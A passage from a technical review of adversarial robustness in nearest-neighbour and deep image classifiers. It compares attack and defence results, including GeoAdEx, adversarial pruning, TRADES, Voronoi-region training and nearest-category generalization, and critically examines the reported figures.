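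Even so, finding all the neighbouring cells is too slow in many dimensions. In their experiments with k above 1, Sitawarin and colleagues considered only the 20 data points nearest to each member of a cell and stopped after 100 seconds per input. These limits can make the search miss cells, so it no longer guarantees the closest adversarial example or a valid lower bound on its distance. The distances in the table, averaged over 100 test inputs, are therefore upper bounds. The best earlier attack is the gradient-based one from *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*.

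| Data set | Data points | Best earlier attack, k = 3 | GeoAdEx, k = 3 | GeoAdEx, k = 7 | GeoAdEx time for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 0.424 | 0.365 | 0.513 | 56 minutes |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 0.193 | 0.145 | 0.215 | 12 minutes |
| Diabetes | 568 | 0.106 | 0.079 | 0.120 | 33 minutes |
| Fourclass | 662 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 24 minutes |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 42 minutes |
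| Letters | 15,000 | 0.113 | 0.109 | 0.115 | 67 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 12,000 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.169 | 107 minutes |

On Covtype, the earlier attack overstated the distance by at least a third, which would have made the classifier look more robust than it is. GeoAdEx's improvement is much smaller on most of the other data sets, and it shrinks as k grows. On average, GeoAdEx reduced the distance by 11% for k = 3 and by 4% for k = 7. For k = 7, the earlier attack was slightly better on three of the seven data sets. The paper reports identical running times for k = 3, 5 and 7, so it is unclear from these figures how running time depends on k.

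There is little reason to use the new search, GeoAdEx, for 1-NN. The exact method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which exploits the small number of binding constraints, took between 2 and 333 seconds per data set, while GeoAdEx took between 15 seconds and more than five hours.

The last two distance columns are also relevant to the theorem for fixed k. Raising k from 3 to 7 increased the average distance by 41% to 53% on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes, though part of the increase may be due to a harder search. It made no difference on the Gaussian data, where the two classes are normal distributions in 20 dimensions with means only one standard deviation apart, so nearly every label is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that a few more neighbours will not help in such a case.

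### Removing conflicting examples

If uncertain labels make 1-NN fragile, one remedy is to delete some training examples. For a chosen radius $r$, Yang and colleagues' version, adversarial pruning, keeps the largest subset of the training data in which examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. Any nearest-neighbour or tree-based classifier can then train on this subset.

To find this subset, they draw a graph with a vertex for each training example and an edge between any two that have different labels and are too close. They then remove as few vertices as possible so that no edges remain. With two classes, this reduces to a matching problem that fast algorithms can solve. With three or more, finding the largest subset is NP-hard, but a greedy method separates the classes by removing at most twice as many examples as necessary.

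In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, pruning a large sample at $r=0.1$ keeps essentially all the negative examples below 0.4 and the positive ones above 0.6. The pruned 1-NN classifier changes its prediction once, at 0.5, so it has the same SAA as the Bayes classifier.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | SAA at ε = 0.1 | VAA on the full training data at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 93% | 60% | 100% |
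| 1-NN after pruning | 95% | 80% | 95% |

VAA ranks the unpruned classifier higher because the measure counts every noisy label as correct. SAA gives the better ranking here, since pruning removes mostly noisy examples and the pruned classifier does better on new inputs.

The choice is less clear for the A at 0, the B at 1, the B at 4 and the A at 9. Pruning at $r=1$ has to remove either the A at 0 or the B at 1. If it removes the A, 1-NN becomes the classifier with a single switch at 6.5, which has a higher SAA than the original 1-NN at ε = 1. If it removes the B, the switches are at 2 and 6.5. Both classifiers have the highest possible SAA, 75%, but they classify every point below 2 differently.

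Wang and colleagues rejected the largest separated subset because of this kind of instability. Their method first marks the examples it must keep. A large majority of such an example's neighbours must share its label, and every training example within the chosen radius must also have a large majority of neighbours with that label. The method then removes as few of the remaining examples as it can. In their tests, more than 95% of about 135 to 160 neighbours had to agree, although the final classifier is still 1-NN.

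They compared this classifier with ordinary 1-NN and with 1-NN trained on additional adversarial examples. It did better at every radius on a two-dimensional artificial data set with 2,000 training examples and on an abalone data set with seven measurements per shell and 500 training examples. On MNIST ones and sevens, it did slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones. This fits the theory, since 2,000 images are a sparse sample in 784 dimensions. The attacks were not exact, so the measured accuracies are upper bounds.

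Yang and colleagues tested their simpler pruning on k-NN classifiers, decision trees and random forests. They report that it consistently improved robustness, beat adversarial training on several data sets and was competitive with defences designed for one type of classifier. Wang and colleagues' method aims to be robust wherever the Bayes classifier is, but the Bayes classifier may itself have an SAA of zero, as in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' example of alternating stretches. Yang and colleagues therefore aim for the r-optimal classifier, which they define as the one with the highest SAA at radius $r$. They interpret their pruning as a way to approximate this classifier from a finite sample.

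Pruning can help only if examples with different labels are close together. On CIFAR-10 they are too far apart for pruning at 8/255 under l-infinity to remove anything, so the pruned and unpruned 1-NN classifiers are identical.

### 1-NN against adversarially trained networks

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, asked how well 1-NN does on images without any changes. Their argument for its robustness uses the distances from an input to the training images. Suppose the nearest training image of the right class is at l2 distance $a$, and the nearest of any other class is at distance $b$. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length $t$ leaves the label right as long as

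$$t < \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

A 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier keeps its prediction if an image moves by less than $(b - a)/2$, where $a$ is the distance from the image to its nearest training image and $b$ is the distance to the nearest training image of any other class. For a training image, $a$ is zero, so the prediction is safe up to half the distance to the nearest image of another class. For a new image, $a$ is usually above zero, and the guarantee shrinks as $a$ gets closer to $b$.

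Hagai and Weiss made 135 two-class tasks from every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). The main competitor was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that teaches a network to label each original image correctly and to give the perturbed version the same output. They trained TRADES against l-infinity perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the other two data sets. The tests also used l2 perturbations, with radii of 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the other two. These radii are the l2 lengths of perturbations that change every pixel value by the full l-infinity limit. The table shows average test accuracies over the 45 tasks from each data set. For the tuned version of TRADES, they chose the settings separately for each task, from up to 600 combinations.

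| Data set and test | 1-NN | TRADES, recommended settings | TRADES, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 75.1% | 95.2% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 58.8% | 58.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 1.74 | 53.0% | 14.1% | 27.9% |
| MNIST, clean | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 79.4% | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, l2 8.4 | 85.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 97.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
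| Fashion-MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 72.7% | 64.6% | 79.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, l2 8.4 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

Tuned TRADES is more accurate than 1-NN under the l-infinity perturbations it was trained against, but 1-NN is much more accurate under l2 perturbations. Hagai and Weiss conclude that 1-NN is more robust when both kinds count. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy across the two is 55.8%, compared with 50.6% for tuned TRADES. Training TRADES on both kinds hardly helped, as its accuracy under l2 was still only 28.6%.

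Hagai and Weiss understate the change when they describe the l2 perturbations as only slightly different from those in training. The l2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the entire l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, and it also allows the adversary to change three colour values by their full range. The result is still a fair criticism of TRADES, because they checked by eye that perturbations of this size did not change what the images showed. But the radius is more than three times the usual one for l2, and nobody had designed the networks for it.

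The l2 results for MNIST are not reliable. The l2 ball of radius 8.4 contains the l-infinity ball of radius 0.3, so no classifier can be more accurate in the l2 ball. But the reported accuracy of 1-NN is 85.4% in the l2 ball and 79.4% in the l-infinity ball. The radius is also far too large. A typical MNIST image has an l2 length of a little over 9, so the midpoint between typical images of two different digits is less than 7 from each, and no classifier could be correct throughout both balls. Fashion-MNIST uses the same radius, so its l2 results may also be unreliable.

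The CIFAR-10 figures have no such contradiction, and they help answer a question the l-infinity measurements left open. 1-NN had an SAA of 100% on the training images at an l2 radius of 1.74, which would be impossible if many of those images were within 3.48 of one with a different label. At the usual l2 radius of 0.5, the balls around differently labelled images therefore seem to overlap rarely or never.

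Hagai and Weiss also tested all 69 CIFAR-10 l-infinity models then available from RobustBench. 1-NN beat almost all of them under l2 at radius 1.74, and also under l-infinity on the training images. One RobustBench model kept less than 5% accuracy under l2. But 1-NN does well on training images because it has memorized them, and the RobustBench models still do better under l-infinity on test images. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on pixels for classifying images, because its accuracy is far too low. They suggest using 1-NN in a better feature space, which would bring back the risks of a learned distance.

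Building the 1-NN search index for one CIFAR-10 task took a third of a second, while training with TRADES took about two hours.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, bring together the results for certain and uncertain labels. They prove that if two classes are more than $2r$ apart, the SAA of k-NN approaches 100% at every radius below $r$ as the sample grows, provided that k shrinks towards zero as a share of the data. This includes k = 1. If the classes are closer together or overlap, k-NN can approach the highest possible SAA, but only after adversarial pruning. Wang and colleagues' negative result is consistent with this because it applies only where labels are uncertain. Their paper also shows that k-NN with a fixed k is robust well inside regions where labels are certain.

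Separation alone does not make a classifier robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a histogram classifier, which divides the space into boxes and takes a majority vote in each. Half of the inputs are positive and lie between 0 and 0.25, and the rest are negative and lie between 0.5 and 1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 contains no data, so the classifier labels it negative by default. The classifier's clean accuracy is essentially perfect, but at ε = 0.1 a perturbation can move every positive input above 0.15 into the empty box, so the SAA is 80%. The 1-NN classifier puts its boundary near 0.375, the middle of the gap, and has an SAA of 100%.

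VAA would hardly reflect the difference. In a sample of 1,000, only the positive example closest to the gap has a cell containing points that the histogram misclassifies, so the histogram's VAA is 99.9%. With other-class regions, the histogram's accuracy is about 80%, the same as its SAA.

CIFAR-10 does not meet the remaining assumption, that the sample is dense. Its training images are well separated, but on Hagai and Weiss's two-class tasks 1-NN still mislabels a quarter of the unperturbed test images. If the underlying classes are as far apart as the training images seem to be, each mislabelled image is at least 3.48 from every training image of its own class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires a training image of the correct class closer than that even at ε = 0, so its guarantee does not apply to these images.

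## What region-based measures show about deep classifiers

The 1-NN classifier on pixels is too inaccurate for photographs, but it may describe part of what robust networks learn. Kim and colleagues pointed out that training for SAA at small radii pushes a network's predictions toward those of 1-NN near the training images. Their argument applies only inside the balls around those images, so experiments are needed to find out how networks behave in the rest of each Voronoi cell.

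### Agreement inside the balls

CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart that, at a radius of 8/255, SAA on the training images equals the share of balls around them in which a network agrees with 1-NN at every point. Based on the PGD results in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, this share is at most about 93% for the paper's adversarially trained network.

Ordinary training already makes a network agree with 1-NN at the training images themselves, simply because both fit the labels. Adversarial training extends the agreement from points to balls, but the balls are tiny. Each spans at most 16/255 of the range of each pixel value, so all 50,000 together fill at most

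$$50{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{16}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3689}$$

of the space of possible images. Nearly all of that space is noise, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but new photographs also fall far outside the balls. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, measured an average l2 distance of 9.2 from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image. No point in an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 is more than 1.74 from the centre.

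The agreement cannot extend to all test images either. In Hagai and Weiss's two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, TRADES with its recommended settings was 20 points more accurate than 1-NN on clean test images, so the two disagreed on at least a fifth of them. A high SAA on test images therefore implies agreement with a different 1-NN classifier, the one built from the test images and their labels.

### Agreement far from the data

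Yang and colleagues studied which labels networks give far from the training data by leaving one class out of the training set and then testing the network on images of that class. A network trained without nines, for example, has to label each nine as some other digit. Their measure, nearest category generalization (NCG) accuracy, is the share of these images that the network labels the same as the nearest training image. The table shows average NCG accuracy, using l2 distance in pixel space to find the nearest image, over ten left-out classes for MNIST and three for each of the other data sets. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes here, and the ImageNet subset has 100. The column headings give the l2 training radii.

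| Data set | Chance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, 2 | TRADES, 2 | TRADES, 4 | TRADES, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% | 49% | 60% | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 24% | 36% | 34% | 37% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 18% | 26% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| ImageNet subset | 1% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

At radius 2, both kinds of robust training led to more agreement with 1-NN than ordinary training did for all 19 left-out classes. TRADES did so for 17 of them at radius 4 and for 16 at radius 8. The effect was substantial on the first three data sets and very small on the ImageNet subset.

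The comparison with chance is less informative than the comparison between training methods. An ordinary network gave 76% of unseen fours the label of their nearest neighbour, but fours look like nines, so the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier may both label most of them as nines. If each labelled 80% of the fours as nines, they would agree on at least 60% of them even if pixel distances had no influence on the network. The resemblance between fours and nines doesn't as easily explain why robust training increases the agreement on the same images.

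A training radius of 2 is four times the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues also tested networks that other researchers had trained at smaller radii, on CIFAR-10 test images with 18 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The network trained at radius 0.25 agreed with 1-NN more often than an ordinary network in only 51 of the 90 cases. The network trained at radius 0.5 did so in 86 cases, and the one trained at radius 1 did so in 88. The effect therefore occurs at the usual radius but nearly disappears at half that radius.

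Yang and colleagues then checked whether the unseen images were close enough to the training data for local robustness to explain the agreement. For each of 300 randomly chosen training images, they used several attacks to find the closest adversarial example, then compared its distance with the distances of the unseen images nearest to that training image. In 186 of 190 models, fewer than 2% of the unseen images were as close as the adversarial example. A robust network may therefore give a distant photograph the label of its nearest training image, yet label that training image differently after a much smaller change chosen by an adversary.

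NCG accuracy is weak evidence about VAA because it checks the network's label only at individual photographs, while VAA requires the right label at every point of the region. A network could agree with 1-NN on every unseen photograph and still have a VAA of zero.

Corrupted images of familiar classes have correct answers, so they also show whether agreement with 1-NN is desirable. At the weakest level of Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, a TRADES network trained at radius 2 agreed with 1-NN on 40% of the images. It was right on 78% of those and on 67% of the rest. The network was therefore right and 1-NN wrong on about 40% of all the images, while the reverse was true of at most 20%. Always following the nearest training image would have lowered the network's accuracy from 71% to between 31% and 51%.

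Yang and colleagues suggest that a high NCG accuracy may be desirable, because networks are more often right when they agree with 1-NN. But this may happen because some images are easy for both classifiers. The pattern mostly persisted among images at similar distances from the training set, so distance is unlikely to be the cause, but the images could be easy in other ways.

Pixel distances also seem to influence what happens inside a robust network. A deep network converts an image into a list of features before it chooses a label. Kim reports in *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning* that distances between images in feature space resemble pixel distances more after robust training than after ordinary training. Some resemblance is expected, because a robust network's features should not change much when the pixels change a little. The NCG results suggest that pixel distances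 also influence the features when the pixels change by larger amounts.

Kim and colleagues wonder whether this could explain why robust networks separate classes less well and generalize worse. The idea is plausible because pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, but they leave it for later work. The NCG experiments are consistent with it, since robust training increased agreement with 1-NN and reduced clean accuracy, but something else could have caused both changes.

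Robust training makes much less difference when the classifier receives learned features instead of pixels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10 features from a separate network, NCG accuracy was 82% after ordinary training and 82% to 85% after robust training. The features already group images by class, so almost any reasonable classifier would often agree with the nearest neighbour.

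### Training on Voronoi regions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to be correct throughout Voronoi regions, bounded only by nearby examples of other classes, so they did not have to choose a radius. To compare these networks with ball-trained ones, they used the normalized area under the accuracy curve,

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{acc}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon,$$

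where acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at radius ε. This is the average accuracy over all radii up to $\epsilon_{\max}$. The planes in the table are the two parallel squares with 450 training points, and the figures for them are averages over 20 training runs.

| Data | Ball-based training | Voronoi training |
|---|---|---|
| Planes, codimension 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Planes, codimension 500 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
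| MNIST | 0.67 (radius 0.3), 0.76 (radius 0.4) | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

On the planes, Voronoi training improved the score by 0.05 in both codimension 10 and codimension 500. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theory suggests that the advantage should grow with codimension, because balls cover less and less of the space around the data while Voronoi cells still cover all of it. Relative to the remaining error, however, the advantage shrank: Voronoi training removed about five sixths of that error in codimension 10 and less than two fifths in codimension 500. Both methods scored 0.07 lower in codimension 500 than in codimension 10, so the regions seem to help but do not remove whatever makes high codimension difficult for these networks.

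On MNIST, the Voronoi-trained network and the Madry model, which was trained at radius 0.3, had nearly the same accuracy under attack up to that radius. Beyond it, the Voronoi-trained network did much better, with 76.3% accuracy at ε = 0.4 compared with 2.6% for the Madry model.

Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the regions. On MNIST, each Voronoi region contains an l-infinity ball of radius almost 0.37, so the Voronoi adversary could move every example farther than the Madry model's adversary could. Training with balls of radius 0.4 raised the average accuracy from 0.67 to 0.76, closing about two thirds of the gap to 0.81. The remaining 0.05 is better evidence that the shape of the regions matters, though it comes from comparing one network per method. Even a real gain at 0.4 would be hard to interpret, since people often see a different digit in images perturbed that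 much.

On CIFAR-10, the two networks had equal averages but different accuracy curves. The Voronoi-trained network had lower clean accuracy but did better against larger perturbations. One would expect this from the size of its regions, each of which contains an l-infinity ball of radius 27/255. Perturbations of that size can change the class that people see, so Voronoi training may penalize a network for recognizing the change.

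All of these figures are upper bounds from only two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps, much like PGD without random starting points. Both need informative gradients, which is a particular concern on MNIST, where a network may in effect round pixels to black or white. Its gradients could then be close to zero in most places, and both attacks could fail even if adversarial examples were nearby. No one seems to have tested the Voronoi-trained networks with AutoAttack, which has shown other defences to be less robust than claimed, so the 76.3% needs confirmation.

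Yang and colleagues later trained networks on other-class Voronoi regions, which they call sub-Voronoi regions, with the TRADES loss. Projecting onto the full region was too slow, so they tried three approximations. The first bounds the region using a random sample of differently labelled images (50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for MNIST). The second is an ellipsoid fitted to the 100 nearest differently labelled images. The third is a ball that reaches at most halfway to the nearest differently labelled image. They also shrank the regions to make them easier to learn. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the three left-out classes.

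| Training region | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | NCG accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Voronoi region | 55% | 52% | 39% |
| Ellipsoid | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Ball with its own radius | 83% | 64% | 36% |
| Ball with a shared radius (TRADES) | 84% | 65% | 37% |
| None (ordinary training) | 100% | 89% | 24% |

Compared with ordinary TRADES, the Voronoi regions increased agreement with 1-NN by about two points and reduced test accuracy by 13 points. Results varied widely between left-out classes, so the two-point gain may be due to chance. On MNIST, every version had test accuracy above 95%, and none consistently had the highest NCG accuracy.

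Because VAA cannot exceed clean accuracy, the networks' 55% accuracy on training images limits their average VAA on those images to 55%, at any radius and under any distance. The 1-NN classifier has 100%. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes Voronoi cells as ensuring that decision boundaries lie as far as possible from the training samples. That would be true of a network that fitted the regions perfectly, but these networks did not fit the training images.

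The approximation may partly explain these results. A random sample of 50 images will usually miss the nearest image of another class, so the regions of different classes can overlap before shrinking. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell avoided most of this problem by using the nearest images. Yang and colleagues also used mostly standard settings without data augmentation and did not try to maximize performance. Their results show that Voronoi training can fail badly on photographs, but a more careful version might do better.

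### The inputs a network assigns to a class

An evaluator can also start from a label and ask which inputs receive it. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of images that it assigns to $c$ with high confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the probability of the class. They clip the values to the valid range and stop when the probability exceeds 0.9.

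They estimate the dimension of the set from many such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction.

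The two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) estimate instead compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second distance is more than $\mu$ times the first with probability $\mu^{-d}$. Half the samples therefore have a ratio above $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. With too few samples the estimate is too low, so Salvatore and colleagues treat large values as lower bounds.

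| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | 2NN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| Samples from an undefended network | about 3,060 | 500 or more |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, both estimates tended to fall as accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose. The participation ratio showed the same pattern in ImageNet networks, and for an undefended one it exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Most of the samples look like noise, except for some from robust networks and the classes with the smallest sets. In a network with 71.07% accuracy under attack, for instance, Salvatore and colleagues could recognize horses, dogs and deer in samples from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

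They propose that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of images confidently classified as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is close to it. To test this, they measured how far the sampling procedure moved each noise image. The squared l2 distance was about 600 for the sets with the lowest dimension and approached zero for those with the highest. They also calculated distances for a simple model in which the set is a random ellipsoid, and there the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises. Even 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation allowed by the usual l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, so the ellipsoid model illustrates the trend but does not explain attacks within that ball.

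The correlation with robustness is informative, but dimension may not be the cause. If a network's output is continuous and the set contains at least one image, the set has the full dimension of the image space, because all sufficiently similar images also have a probability above 0.9. The estimates therefore describe how the samples spread out, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues drew them. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network needs only a tiny change to confidently label noise as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise and their ratio stays close to 3,072. A high ratio and a short distance may then both result from the same sensitivity.

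A control experiment with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, fits this reading. Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of images matching a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom".

The threshold of 0.9 is a further complication because it excludes many photographs that a robust network classifies correctly. Robust networks typically give correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images a probability of 60% to 70%, while undefended networks often give 95% or more. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a constant greater than 1, before converting them to probabilities, would enlarge the sets without changing any labels or the network's SAA. Repeating the experiment with a threshold adjusted to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

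The ideal classifier also differs between the two approaches. A classifier with perfect global Voronoi-epsilon robustness must give every noise image the label of its nearest photograph, even though noise is typically at an l2 distance of 16 or more from any photograph. Salvatore and colleagues regard confident labels for noise as the underlying fault. A network could satisfy both ideals by giving noise the nearest photograph's label with low confidence, since VAA does not depend on confidence. But neither property implies the other, so a network with small confident sets could still have a low VAA.

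### VAA values for deep networks

None of the three versions of Kim and colleagues' paper reports a VAA value for a deep network. No known later work reports one either, though one may exist. The case for VAA therefore rests on theorems and small examples, and nobody has shown that it would rank real networks differently from SAA.

Other published results allow some estimates. For the network in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, SAA on the training images is at most about 93%, and the same bound applies to accuracy with other-class regions. The network's VAA could be higher if some training images have near-copies with the same label, but it cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 99.8%.

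At larger radii, the VAA of current networks is probably low. In Hagai and Weiss's two-class CIFAR-10 tasks, tuned TRADES networks averaged 27.9% accuracy under l2 perturbations of up to 1.74. A ball of that radius lies inside a test image's Voronoi cell if no other test image is within 3.48. Test images are on average 9.2 from the nearest of 50,000 training images, and each task has only 2,000 test images, so few should have a neighbour that close. VAA on the test images would then be at most slightly above 27.9% at this radius, and global robustness could not be higher. These networks were trained against l-infinity perturbations, and networks trained against l2 perturbations might do better.

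Measuring robustness directly with other-class regions would add the most at radii where balls around differently labelled images overlap. For CIFAR-10's training images under l-infinity, these are radii above 27/255. But perturbations of that size can change what an image shows, so the evaluator would also need people to judge the perturbed images.
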